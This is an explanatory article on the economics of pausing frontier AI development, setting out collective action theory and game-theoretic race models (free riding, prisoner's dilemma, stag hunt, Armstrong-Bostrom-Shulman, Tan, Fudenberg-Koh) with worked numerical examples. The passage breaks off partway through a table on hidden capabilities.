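# Why profit, politics and competition make it hard to pause frontier AI

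## Why a pause is a collective action problem

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the work of building their successors. A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, do most of that work and compete hard with one another. Many of their employees think the field may soon move too fast to control. In July 2026 employees of these companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a short statement that asks the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately slowing frontier AI development. Fortune (2026) counted more than 1,200 signatures, including those of Anthropic's chief executive and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. The signatories wrote that each company and each country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" down.

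Several of the signatories run AI companies and could presumably slow down on their own, but Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, explained in a comment beside his signature that no individual actor is willing to stop alone. His colleague Shantanu Jain, whose comment appears in The Indian Express' *OpenAI, Google, Meta staff sign letter calling for mechanisms to pace AI*, thought that full acceleration serves each company and country even where it does not serve humanity. Social scientists call this a collective action problem, in which all members of a group would gain if all acted a certain way, but each gains by leaving it to the others.

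### What a pause would stop, and who would have to join

A pause is a stop, for a set time or until a condition is met, to making frontier models more capable. Pacing is deliberately slowing the growth of capabilities so that safety work can keep up, and a pause is its extreme case. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) mathematically models two competing AI firms that each choose a development speed between zero (a pause) and one (racing at full speed).

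During a pause, developers would stop training stronger models, but people could go on using existing ones. The best-known proposal, an open letter of March 2023, asked laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. No pause followed, as *Against Coercion* (2026) notes. Even a halt to training might not have stopped progress. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) points out that capabilities grow both from more computing power and from better algorithms, so limiting one still allows progress through the other. A company that stopped its large training runs but kept its researchers working on algorithms would come out of the pause with a better model ready to train. To hold capabilities still, a pause would therefore have to restrict research too, which is much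 harder for outsiders to observe than a data centre.

A pause would have to include everyone close enough to the frontier to take the lead while the others stopped. The Indian Express lists staff of OpenAI, Google, Meta, Mistral, Microsoft, Thinking Machines and Anthropic among the signatories, but its list includes no Chinese company. US laboratories and policymakers fear that slowing down alone would give China the lead, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. A pause broad enough to address that fear would need governments to take part and a way to check compliance. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) describes one proposed version, in which the United States and China each declare their computing power, inspectors count chips and audit data centres, and developers train models only in audited clusters.

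### Free riding and the size of the group

Social scientists once took it for granted that people with a common interest would act on it. *The Logic of Collective Action*, by the American economist Mancur Olson (1965), disputed that assumption and is still a central text on the subject. Its first example is an industry of many small producers, who would all earn more if they all produced less, because the price of their product would rise. But a firm that cuts only its own output loses sales while the price hardly moves, and its competitors benefit from whatever small rise there is. So each firm keeps producing, the price falls, and they all end up poorer even though none of them made a mistake.

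Olson calls the higher price a collective good, meaning one that nobody can feasibly withhold from the rest of the group once one member has it. A free rider enjoys such a good but leaves others to provide it. The philosopher Tim Juvshik applied the idea to the 2023 letter soon after it came out. He argued that if some companies halted their experiments, others would have a financial interest in continuing and would still share the benefits of safer development. The lower risk seems to fit the definition better than AI itself, which Juvshik describes as the public good, because companies sell access to AI and can refuse it to people who don't pay. A laboratory that pauses makes the world a little safer for its competitors too, whether or not they pause.

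Olson argues that the severity of free riding depends mostly on the size of the group. In the dictionary entry *collective action*, Olson (2008) explains that if ten identical members share a benefit, each gets a tenth of what its own effort produces, and if a million share it, each gets a millionth. A large group will not act in its common interest unless someone coerces the members or offers them "selective incentives", which are rewards and penalties that depend on whether the individual member did its part. Taxes work this way, as do union rules that make membership a condition of employment. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom records that Olson's claim soon became known as the "zero contribution thesis", though the name overstates it, because Olson exempted small groups. In a small group, one member may get enough of the benefit to make supplying the good alone worthwhile, and everyone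 notices when somebody stops contributing. Olson cites David Hume's example of two neighbours who agree to drain a meadow they own in common, since each can see that the whole project fails if he does not do his part, whereas a thousand neighbours would never manage it.

There are few frontier developers, and they watch each other closely. Based on group size alone, they should have a decent chance of agreeing to a pause.

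Olson, however, distinguishes between collective goods that newcomers can share without reducing what others get, such as a tax cut for a whole industry, and those they cannot, such as a high market price. Customers will buy only so many units at that price, so each sale by one firm leaves fewer for the others. Firms that hold back output to keep the price up therefore need nearly every competitor to join them. A single holdout can increase its output to replace what the others withhold and take the whole gain. Since every firm knows this, each can demand a lot in return for cooperating. A pause has both properties, because everyone shares the lower danger, but a laboratory that keeps going takes customers from those that stopped.

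Olson allows that a holdout need not defeat a collective agreement if its costs rise steeply as it expands. That could matter for AI, since a laboratory cannot quickly double its chips and data centres. But this probably only eases the problem, because a holdout can take the lead by building the next model, without serving the whole market.

The same logic affects who gets heard in politics. Olson observed that industries with a few large firms organise easily, while consumers and taxpayers mostly do not, so a small industry can win a tariff at the expense of millions of people who each lose a little. He cites a count of 421 trade associations in the American metal products industry, of which 153 had fewer than 20 members. The profits of fast AI development go to a small set of companies and investors who know what they stand to lose from a pause, while the danger is spread thinly over everyone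 else. But Olson thought that particular industries had outsized power only over matters special to themselves, and that business as a whole had no such advantage on broad national questions, where it faced other large organised groups. If he was right, the AI companies' advantage should shrink as more people join the argument over the pace of AI.

### Racing to the bottom

Olson explains why producers fail to restrain themselves, and the phrase "race to the bottom" describes how standards fall over time. The phrase comes from the study of governments that compete for companies. A US company may incorporate in any state, wherever its headquarters are, and that state's law covers much of how the company governs itself. In his 1933 dissent in the Supreme Court case *Louis K. Liggett Co. v. Lee*, Justice Louis Brandeis described states loosening their corporate law to attract incorporations,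 a race of "laxity". The legal scholar William Cary repeated the charge in a 1974 article about Delaware, now the legal home of about two thirds of the 500 largest US companies.

One state relaxes its corporate law and draws companies away from its neighbours, who relax theirs to win the companies back. In the simplest version, after several rounds each state has roughly the share of companies it started with, but the rules are weaker everywhere. The worry is that AI developers will weaken safety testing in the same way, with one company shortening its tests to release a model sooner and the next shortening its own to keep up.

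Scholars disagree about how often competition leads to a race to the bottom. Some hold that competition between jurisdictions produces better law, and standards sometimes rise, as when other states adopted California's strict environmental rules. A race to the bottom among AI developers is therefore possible, but showing that it is happening takes evidence beyond the fact that they compete.

### A worked example with two firms

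Axios called the laboratories' position "the classic prisoner's dilemma". In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, though both would be better off cooperating. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* treats Olson's whole argument as a prisoner's dilemma with many players. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) gives a version for AI in which two rivals get 3 each if both hold back and 2 each if both race, while a lone racer gets 4 and the other gets 0. The paper rejects this model, arguing that racing is worse for the racer than those numbers imply. Whether the laboratories face a prisoner's dilemma therefore depends on the payoffs, as a small example shows.

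The numbers here are invented for illustration. Two firms, A and B, each choose to pause or to race.

- If both pause, each earns 50 and there is no danger.
- If one races alone, it earns 90 and the other earns 10, with a 20% chance of disaster.
- If both race, each earns 50, with a 25% chance of disaster.

A disaster wipes out both firms' profits, and each firm loses a further amount, L. L covers only what the firm itself would lose and care about, so the calculation leaves out harm to everyone else.

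The table shows A's expected payoffs, and B's are symmetric. A firm that races alone has an 80% chance of keeping its 90 and a 20% chance of losing L, so its expected payoff is 0.8 × 90 − 0.2L, or 72 − 0.2L. The other entries are calculated the same way.

| | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | 50 | 8 − 0.2L |
| **A races** | 72 − 0.2L | 37.5 − 0.25L |

If B pauses, A gains by racing when 72 − 0.2L is more than 50, which holds when L is below 110. If B races, A gains by racing too when 37.5 − 0.25L is more than 8 − 0.2L, which holds when L is below 590. The second threshold is much higher because pausing achieves little once B is racing. A cuts the chance of disaster only from 25% to 20%, and its profit in the good outcome drops from 50 to 10. Both firms pausing beats both firms racing at every value of L, but L affects whether they can reach that outcome.

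| L | Both pause | A races alone | A pauses alone | Both race | Kind of game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 62 | −2 | 25 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 300 | 50 | 12 | −52 | −37.5 | Stag hunt |
| 700 | 50 | −68 | −132 | −137.5 | Pausing is always best |

With L below 110, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Racing is the better choice for each player whatever the other does. Both racing is therefore the only equilibrium, meaning a set of choices from which no player can gain by changing its own choice alone. The obstacle is temptation. At L = 50, A would earn 12 more by racing even if it knew for certain that B had stopped, so a promise from B does not help and the payoffs have to change. A fine on racing of a little over 12 would remove A's reason to race against a rival that pauses, and a fine above 27 would make pausing A's better choice whatever B did. Olson's term for such a fine is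 a selective incentive.

When L is between 110 and 590, the game is a stag hunt, in which each player wants to cooperate if the other does and to defect if the other defects. Hume's meadow comes close to this. There are two equilibria, one where both firms pause and one where both race, and the obstacle to a pause is distrust. At L = 300, A should pause if it thinks B is at least 28% likely to pause too. At L = 150, the threshold is about 73%. So the more a firm fears disaster for itself, the less trust it needs. A pause is harder with more rivals. If A needs five other firms to pause and thinks each is 90% likely to do so, independently of the rest, the chance that all five pause is only 59%.

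Above 590 each firm pauses for its own sake, whatever it expects of the other.

The two firms may also disagree about L. Suppose A estimates it at 300 and B at 50. B will race whatever A does. A would gladly pause if it could trust its rival to do the same, but it will race because it expects B to. One firm that dismisses the danger is therefore enough to make both race.

John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote that he signed *Pacing the Frontier* because it "helps establish common knowledge" that coordination may be needed. Such knowledge helps in a stag hunt, where each firm's choice depends on what it expects of the others, but by itself it changes nothing in a prisoner's dilemma. Gao's remark that nobody will stop alone and Axios' point that a laboratory which slows by itself risks defeat are consistent with either game, because in both the best reply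 to a racing rival is to race. The games differ only in what a company would do if it were sure that all the others had stopped.

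## How the prize for coming first shifts effort from safety to speed

In the two-firm example, a firm that raced alone earned 90 and left its rival with 10. Most of the temptation to race comes from that gap, which reflects a prize, the extra profit or power that goes to whoever reaches a capability first. A firm can improve its chance of winning the prize by spending more or by taking less care. Economists have a well-developed theory of how firms compete by spending, and models of the AI race add the option of taking less care.

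### Patent races

In a patent race, several firms pursue the same invention, and the first to succeed wins the exclusive right to sell it. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) builds on the patent-race papers of Glenn Loury (1979), Partha Dasgupta and Joseph Stiglitz (1980), and Christopher Harris and John Vickers (1987). In Loury's model, each firm chooses how much to invest, and a larger investment makes an early discovery more likely without guaranteeing it. Each firm considers how investing more improves its own chance of winning but ignores how it reduces the other firms' chances, so the firms tend to invest more than is best for them as a group.

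Suppose a patent is worth 100 and each firm's chance of winning equals its share of all research spending. With two firms, each spends 25 in equilibrium and has an even chance of winning, the same as if both spent 1. With five firms, each spends 16, but the total rises from 50 to 80 and each firm's expected profit falls from 25 to 4. Loury similarly found that extra rivals reduce each firm's investment but bring the invention forward. In Dasgupta and Stiglitz's model, firms keep entering while they expect a profit, so the number of competitors depends on the prize. Harris and Vickers found that in races with many stages, the leader works harder than the follower, and both work hardest when they are close together.

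Tan (2026) points out in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* that in these models, a losing firm can lose no more than what it has already spent on research. Racing may waste money, but customers get the invention sooner. The models don't account for an invention that could harm everyone, including the firms that lost the race, or for the possibility that the winner won by being careless.

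### A race in which safety costs speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a short model that later work on AI races often starts from. Several teams compete to build the first true AI, which is assumed to be extremely powerful. Each team has a capability, c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, μ. Each team then chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). A team's score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first.

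Total safety always lowers a team's score by one point, so μ measures how much skill matters compared with risk-taking. If μ is 0.1, a reckless weak team easily beats a careful strong one, whereas at 10, skill decides most races and skimping on safety gains little.

Once a team wins, only its own precautions matter. Its AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. A team doesn't care who wins if e = 0, and regards a rival's success as no better than a disaster if e = 1. In *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) restate the expected payoffs as s for the winner and (1 − e)s for every loser.

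Suppose two teams have capabilities of 0.9 and 0.6, know each other's strength, and have an enmity, e, of 0.5. In equilibrium, the stronger team wins with a safety level equal to its lead divided by e, or 0.3 / 0.5 = 0.6. Its score is therefore 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3. The weaker team could overtake it by choosing a safety level just under 0.3, but winning that way would be worth about 0.3. Letting the leader win is worth 0.5 × 0.6, also 0.3, so the weaker team has no reason to overtake.

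If the leader chose a safety level of 0.7, its score would fall to 0.2. The weaker team could then win with a safety level just under 0.4, which is worth more to it than the 0.35 it would get from losing. So the leader stops at 0.6, and the chance of disaster is 40%, even though the leader is well ahead and would prefer to be safer. With enmity at 1, the leader's safety level drops to 0.3 and the chance of disaster rises to 70%.

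To find the average risk, Armstrong and colleagues work out the equilibrium for n teams under different assumptions about what the teams know. The derivation is simplest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. All teams then choose the same safety level s, so each wins with probability 1/n. If one team cuts its safety by a small amount, ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e. But the cut also makes the AI more dangerous in the cases where the team would have won anyway, which lowers its expected payoff by ε/n. The gain equals the loss when se/μ = 1/n, which gives s = μ/(en).

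The results for all the information conditions are as follows.

- **Nobody knows any capability.** The chance of disaster is 1 − μ/(en) when μ is below en, and zero otherwise.
- **Each team knows only its own capability.** Write k for en − e + 1. A team with capability c chooses s = c/k, up to a maximum of 1. The chance of disaster is 1 − nμ/((n + 1)k) when μ is below k, and kⁿ/((n + 1)μⁿ) otherwise.
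- **Every team knows every capability.** The winner chooses its lead divided by e, up to a maximum of 1. The chance of disaster is 1 − μ/(e(n + 1)) when μ is below e. Otherwise one adds (μ − e)ⁿ⁺¹/(e(n + 1)μⁿ) to that expression.

These formulas give the following chances of disaster.

| Teams | Enmity | μ | Nobody knows | Each knows its own | All know everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
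| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

The teams don't benefit from this. In the first row with full information, each team's expected payoff is about 0.17. If both had chosen total safety, each would still have had an even chance of winning, with an expected payoff of 0.5.

### Rivals, hostility and information

Less hostility between teams makes the race safer in every version of the model, because a team that minds less if its rival wins has less reason to take risks. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that teams could reduce hostility by building trust, sharing discoveries or merging their projects.

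Adding teams usually makes the race more dangerous. With full information, the two best of many teams are likely to be closer in capability than the only two teams in a small race, so the winner has a smaller lead and less room for safety. More teams can make the race safer when teams know only their own capability and skill matters a lot, because only weak teams then take risks, and a weak team seldom beats a large field. At an enmity of 0.5 and μ of 5, going from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster from 3% to about 1.3%. This narrow exception probably doesn't apply to the frontier companies, because they can test each other's released models.

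The effect of information surprised Armstrong and colleagues. The race is at least as dangerous when teams know something about capabilities as when they know nothing, because a team that doesn't know where it stands cannot tell whether cutting corners would decide the outcome. Whether it is more dangerous for teams to know only their own capability or everyone's depends on the numbers used, as the last two rows of the table show.

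The teams in the model cannot make agreements, so information about each other's progress only helps them compete. Real companies that wanted to agree on a pause would need to know what the others were doing, and Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that secrecy can get in the way of trust. The model therefore doesn't show that AI companies should hide their progress.

### Racing at a loss

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that could do a wide range of cognitive tasks at least as well as humans. Each firm divides limited resources between speed, which improves its chance of being first, and safety, which lowers the risk of catastrophe but delays AGI.

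In the model, when the same total resources are split among more firms, a larger share goes to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to end in catastrophe. Firms expect to gain from AGI when the market is below a critical size, but above that size they race even though they expect AGI to leave them worse off.

A simpler contest with invented numbers behaves in the same way. Suppose a success is worth 100 to the winner and nothing to the other firms, while a catastrophe costs every firm 100. The firms have equal resources, and each firm's chance of winning is proportional to what it spends on speed. The chance that the winner causes a catastrophe equals the share of its resources that it put into speed. In equilibrium:

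| Firms | Share spent on speed, and chance of catastrophe | Expected payoff of each firm |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20% | 20 |
| 3 | 25% | 0 |
| 4 | 27% | −9 |
| 5 | 29% | −14 |

A firm with one rival builds the AGI itself half the time, so its own caution greatly affects the danger. With four rivals, the firm builds it only a fifth of the time, and its caution protects it only in those cases. That caution also lowers its chance of winning.

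The critical size in this example is three firms. With five, each firm expects to lose 14, and all would be better off if nobody built AGI. But a firm that quit while the other four carried on would expect to lose 29, because it would still suffer any catastrophe but could no longer win. Wioletta Dziuda gave the same explanation in UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, saying that firms face the catastrophe whether or not they are in the market, so they "may as well participate" and hope to win.

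This also explains why a company might race while sincerely asking for regulation. In the five-firm example, a firm that alone cut its spending on speed to 10% would expect to lose 20 instead of 14. If a rule held all five to 10%, each would expect to gain 8. Ethan Bueno de Mesquita told UChicago News that firms may support regulation because "common constraints reduce pressure to sacrifice safety". A company's appeal for rules is therefore consistent with self-interest and doesn't show that it is lying about the danger. The company may still be insincere, because a firm could also want rules that hurt its competitors more.

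According to UChicago News, a firm in the model can sometimes gain by slowing down alone if it can convincingly commit to doing so. In the two-firm example, if one firm binds itself to spend 10% on speed, the other's best response is to lower its own share from 20% to about 15%. The first firm's expected payoff rises from 20 to 22, but its rival's rises from 20 to 38, so each firm would rather the other made the commitment. The commitment has to be binding because the first firm could do better still by quietly speeding up again once its rival had slowed.

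### When more resources help

Giving AI companies fewer resources may not always make the race safer. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that more resources per firm always bring AGI forward, but that the effect on the chance of catastrophe reverses at the critical market size. UChicago News reports that extra resources may improve safety when there are fewer firms, because each can do more safety work alongside its work on capabilities.

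Impatience can produce this reversal. Suppose we add to the example that AGI arrives sooner when the firms spend more on speed, and that they care less about gains and losses further in the future. The two firms expect to gain from AGI, so they want it soon. When resources are scarce, AGI is far off and extra speed brings the gain much closer. With ample resources, AGI will come soon anyway, so the firms can put more into safety. The chance of catastrophe falls from about 25% towards 20% as their resources grow.

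When five firms compete to build AGI, they expect to lose from it and would like to delay it. If resources are scarce, a firm that slows down can delay the loss by a long time, so it has some reason to hold back. If resources are ample, slowing down hardly delays the loss, and the prize for coming first outweighs the benefit of waiting. As resources grow, the chance of catastrophe rises from about 25% towards 29%. With exactly three firms, it stays at 25% regardless of their resources.

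So a limit on computing power could backfire in an industry with two firms but help in one with five. The cutoff in the example comes from invented payoffs, so it isn't an estimate of how many AI companies would be too many.

Gan reaches a similar conclusion about the number of competitors in a different way. More laboratories make each one race harder if the danger to the whole industry at a given level of research does not depend on the number of laboratories. If each laboratory adds its own fixed amount of danger, each may do less research as others join, but total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculates. This resembles Loury's result, where each firm tries less hard but the industry goes faster. Merging laboratories would therefore lower the risk in most of these models, but it would also concentrate power, a harm that is not included in any of them.

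### The fear of coming second

A firm normally has a good reason to delay an irreversible investment with an uncertain outcome, because waiting lets it learn more and avoid an expensive mistake. Tan cites work by the economist Helen Weeds (2002) in which both rivals hold back for this reason, each content to wait while the other does. Tan argues that fear of being second can outweigh this reason in a race for AGI, even though the case for waiting would seem stronger there because the mistake could be a global disaster.

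Two players can each deploy an AGI worth V at a sunk cost of I. It is safe with probability π, which rises with the time spent on safety research. The first to deploy is the leader, and the other, the follower, keeps a share S of the value. If the AGI is unsafe, each player loses D. The payoffs are:

- Leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I
- Follower: SπV − (1 − π)D

The expected loss from disaster, (1 − π)D, is the same whether a player leads or follows, so it cancels when the player compares the two. Leading is better whenever V is above I/((1 − 2S)π), however large the disaster would be. But D still affects whether deployment is worth doing at all, because the leader expects a gain only when V is above (I + (1 − π)D)/((1 − S)π). Tan calls the range between these thresholds the "suicide region", where players deploy even though they expect to lose by it.

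Suppose I is 10, π is 50%, D is 100 and the follower gets nothing. A player would rather lead than follow once AGI is worth more than 20, but expects to profit from deploying only if it is worth more than 120. If AGI is worth 60, the leader expects to lose 30 and the follower 50, so the player deploys. Raising D to 1,000 leaves the lower threshold at 20 but moves the upper one to 1,020, so a worse disaster widens the suicide region without making either player less keen to be first. With D at 100, a social planner who counted both players' losses would wait until AGI was worth 220.

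Tan contrasts this with nuclear deterrence. A state that refrains from a first strike keeps the peace, at least for the moment, so a more destructive war gives it a stronger reason to hold back. In the AGI model, waiting doesn't protect a state in this way, because its rival's AGI may cause the same disaster.

A player gets the follower's payoff only if the other one deploys. If neither deploys, both get 0 and the safety research continues. In the example with AGI worth 60, a player who is sure that its rival will wait should wait too, because waiting gives it 0 and deploying gives it −30. The game is therefore a stag hunt, in which each player's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do.

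The size of the disaster then matters. Suppose that if both players try to deploy at once, each has an even chance of being first, so each expects −40. A player should wait if it thinks there is more than a 25% chance that its rival will wait. With D at 1,000, a chance of just over 2% is enough. As in the earlier game between firms A and B, a player needs less trust in its rival to wait when the disaster would be worse. Tan concludes nearly the opposite, that the size of the danger has no deterrent effect.

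Tan anticipates part of this objection. A 2025 RAND paper by Abraham, Kavner and Moon found that mutual restraint can be stable when the expected cost of disaster exceeds the advantage of moving first. Tan replies that their model describes the choice before a race begins, and that once the race is under way, the opponent's acceleration is the default. That may be how the players see the race, but it is an assumption about their beliefs and does not follow from the payoffs. Tan also finds that a leader who could verify that its rival was unable to deploy would again weigh the full danger. So the cancellation seems to hold when a player is convinced that its rival is about to deploy, and to weaken as the player becomes less certain.

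In Tan's model, the race gets worse when each player believes it is the safer one. Each then has an extra incentive to be first, equal to D times the difference between its own chance of building a safe AGI and its rival's. If D is 100 and a player puts its own chance at 60% and its rival's at 50%, the incentive is worth 10, enough to cover the whole sunk cost. If D is 1,000, it is worth 100, and the player would deploy an AGI of no commercial value just to stop the rival from going first. Tan sees this reasoning in the public justifications of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. Both rivals can believe they are the safer one, though at least one must be wrong, and the people who worry most about disaster then have the strongest reason to hurry.

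### How well the assumptions hold

These models mostly assume that one developer wins. AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) describes several companies competing for the lead at the start of 2026. In its scenario, two of them trail the leader by only one month. Such a narrow lead would be alarming in Armstrong and colleagues' model, where the winner's safety level depends on its lead. But if rivals can catch up in a month, coming first may be worth only a month of extra sales.

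Shrinking the advantage of coming first changes the results a lot. In Tan's example, the suicide region disappears once the follower keeps about 45% of the value, either because it catches up or because a windfall clause obliges the winner to share. In *Racing to the Precipice*, with two teams, full information and μ at 1, lowering enmity from 1 to 0.1 cuts the chance of disaster from 67% to about 10%. An enmity of 1 seems too high for most commercial rivals, since the head of a losing laboratory would presumably rather see a competitor get rich than see a disaster.

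Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that people may overestimate the benefits of winning, and that racing makes opponents more likely to race. If they are right about the prize, part of the race is based on a mistake, but the mistake still affects what companies do because they act on the prize they expect. A large advantage is more plausible if AI can soon speed up AI research, since a small lead could then grow instead of closing. Nobody has yet observed enough of that process to know how large a lasting lead would be.

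In Gan's model, if every laboratory immediately published its findings about capabilities, they would all work from the same frontier. With no prize for coming first, they would slow to the pace they would have chosen together. Gan notes that real open-source releases fall well short of this, because they come late, leave some research private and reach foreign rivals. Still, much of the hurry in the model depends on being able to keep a lead.

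Each model assumes in a different way that safety slows development. Armstrong and colleagues subtract safety from the score, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues draw safety and speed from one budget, and Tan lets safety grow only with time. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) states as fact that developing AGI without regard for safety is faster and easier. That is probably true of a developer that skips all precautions, but not every piece of safety work necessarily slows a company down. Training models on human feedback, which researchers developed partly for safety, also made chatbots much more useful. Gan assumes that half of what laboratories learn about safety at their usual pace requires no dedicated computing power. That share is a modelling choice, not a measurement, though it seems reasonable that researchers would learn something about safety from building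 and using models.

Companies have a reason to pursue safety without any agreement when it also improves the product. The race models apply best to precautions that mainly slow a company down, such as testing a finished AI system for another three months or leaving a dangerous training method unused. A pause would require these same precautions. In all of these models, each firm chooses its level of effort once, whereas *Cooperating against Catastrophe* lets firms change their speed during the race.

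## When shared danger slows profit-seeking firms and when it does not

A firm that can change its speed during a race can slow down, watch its rival, and speed up again if the rival keeps going. This makes restraint less risky than in the one-shot race models. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh work out when the ability to respond this way is enough to slow two firms that care only about their own profits. Gan studies similar firms, but each chooses one pace for the whole race. They go much faster than they would under a common rule, a limit that binds every competitor. Much of the difference between the two results comes from a few assumptions that evidence could eventually test.

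### Pacing against a safety threshold

In the pacing model of *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, each firm chooses a speed between zero and one at every moment, and its capability is its total progress so far. If time is measured in years, a firm running at full speed gains one unit of capability a year. A safety threshold, which represents the state of alignment research or the readiness of institutions, rises by g units a year whatever the firms do. If g = 0.6, a firm that starts at the threshold and runs at full speed for a year ends up 0.4 units above it.

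The hazard is the chance per unit of time of a catastrophe, given that none has happened yet. It is zero while the more capable firm is at or below the threshold. Once that firm passes the threshold, the hazard is positive, and it stays level or rises as the firm moves further above. A catastrophe permanently ends both firms' profits. Stopping doesn't end the danger immediately, because models already above the threshold remain dangerous until safety catches up.

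Before a catastrophe, a firm with capability A whose rival has capability B earns e^(αA − βB) a year. The firm's own progress raises its profit at rate α, and its rival's progress lowers that profit at rate β. Since α is larger than β, both firms earn more when they advance at the same pace. Development costs nothing, and the firms discount future profits at rate r.

Suppose the firms are tied, exactly on the threshold. A profit stream that grows at rate m and is discounted at rate r is worth 1/(r − m) times its current level.

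- If both firms pace at speed g, profits grow at g(α − β) and there is no danger. Each firm's future is worth 1/(r − g(α − β)).
- If both race, profits grow at α − β. A constant hazard h works like extra discounting, so each firm's future is worth 1/(r + h − (α − β)).

Pacing is worth at least as much as racing when h is at least (1 − g)(α − β), the profit growth the firms give up by pacing.

With g = 0.6, α − β = 0.1 and r = 0.15, the cutoff is 0.04, or 4% a year. Pacing is worth 1/(0.15 − 0.06), or about 11.1 times current annual profit. Racing is worth 14.3 times current annual profit at a hazard of 2% a year and 9.1 times at 6%.

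A real hazard would probably rise as the firms pulled away from the threshold. The condition therefore uses the effective hazard, which is the constant hazard that would give racing the same value as the rising one does. Suppose the hazard starts at zero and climbs steadily during a race, reaching 4.7% after ten years and 9.4% after twenty. Firms that discount at 15% value this race as if the hazard were a constant 4%. For firms that discount at 25%, the effective hazard is only about 2.4%, because they give little weight to the later years, when much of the danger comes. The cutoff is 4% for both, so the impatient firms race while the patient ones are just willing to pace.

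### Whether the rival follows

That condition compares a world where both firms pace with one where both race, but each firm controls only its own speed. If a firm holds back by one unit and its rival does the same, it loses α in profit growth and regains β. If the rival keeps racing, the firm loses α and regains nothing. The second case gives a higher cutoff of (1 − g)α. With α = 0.3 and β = 0.2, the two cutoffs are 4% and 12% a year.

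Below 4%, the firms race. Each can secure the racing payoff by going at full speed, because its rival cannot overtake it and the hazard depends only on how far the leading firm is from safety. Permanent pacing is worth less than the racing payoff, so neither firm would stick to it.

Between 4% and 12%, racing and pacing are both possible. Each firm will pace if it expects the other to, which makes this region a stag hunt. Some company heads describe their preferences this way. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) quote an exchange at the World Economic Forum in January 2026 in which Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind, was asked if he would advocate a pause knowing that every competitor would join. "I think so," he replied. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, agreed that this would be better for the world but thought an enforceable agreement would be very hard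 to reach.

Above 12%, pacing is still an equilibrium, but racing in all circumstances no longer is, because a firm that was ahead would gain by slowing to the threshold's pace for a while, even if its rival never slowed. Only a leader can reduce the hazard by slowing down. If a firm that is level with a racing rival slows, the rival sets the frontier and the hazard does not fall.

Whether a leader will slow down depends on the size of its lead. Suppose the hazard is a constant 6% and one firm is at the threshold, one unit ahead of its rival. Racing is worth 9.1 to the leader. If it slows to the threshold's pace, the rival catches up in two and a half years. Slowing is worth 9.3 if the rival also slows once it catches up, but only 8.0 if the rival keeps racing. With a lead of more than about 1.15 units, the leader would rather race even if it trusted the rival to slow after catching up.

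So a close race helps in the pacing model, because the leader gives up less before its rival draws level. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, by contrast, a narrow lead leaves the winner less room for safety.

Safety can also fall too far behind for a pause to be worthwhile to firms. At the same 6% hazard, two tied firms above the threshold will pause only if safety would take less than about 1.8 years to catch up with them. Otherwise they race, because during a longer pause their profits would not grow and the danger would continue. Firms that delay a pause may therefore lose their reason to pause.

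Faster safety progress makes pacing easier but can't guarantee it. Raising g from 0.6 to 0.8 halves both cutoffs, to 2% and 6%. But if the hazard rises in proportion to the distance above the threshold, racing can remain an equilibrium even when safety advances almost as fast as the firms can, because racing firms then stay close to the threshold, where the hazard is low, for a long time.

Two firms might agree to pace and threaten to race forever if either breaks the agreement. The threat is credible as long as the hazard never exceeds the upper cutoff. It then sustains pacing exactly when pacing is worth at least as much as racing. Retaliation can therefore sustain an agreement, but it cannot make firms pace at a lower level of danger.

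With the numbers used here, the firms could also reach an equilibrium in which they take turns at risky development, and both expect to earn more than they would by pacing. Regulators therefore couldn't assume that voluntary cooperation would lead the firms to settle on the threshold. However, the firms in this model lose only their profits in a catastrophe. If they also cared about the harm to everyone else, they would pace at lower hazards.

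### Hidden capabilities

The analysis so far assumes that each firm knows exactly how capable its rival is. In practice, laboratories use new models internally before releasing them, so *Cooperating against Catastrophe* also considers a fixed lag, L, between developing a capability and deploying it. The rival learns of the capability only at deployment, which is also when the capability starts to earn money and add danger.

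A firm that breaks a pacing agreement can race for L years before its rival responds. By then it leads by (1 − g)L units, and the rival cannot catch up because neither firm can exceed full speed. Below the lower cutoff, the firms would not pace at any lag. At or above the upper cutoff, pacing survives any lag. Between the cutoffs, pacing survives only up to a maximum lag, beyond which a firm gains by cheating.

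The table shows that lag for a constant hazard, again with g = 0.6 and r = 0.15. In both columns, α − β is 0.1, so the lower cutoff stays at 4%. But in the right-hand column, each firm's profit depends much more on which firm is ahead.

| Hazard per year | Longest lag if α = 0.3 and β = 0.2 | Longest lag if α = 1.1 and β = 1.0 |
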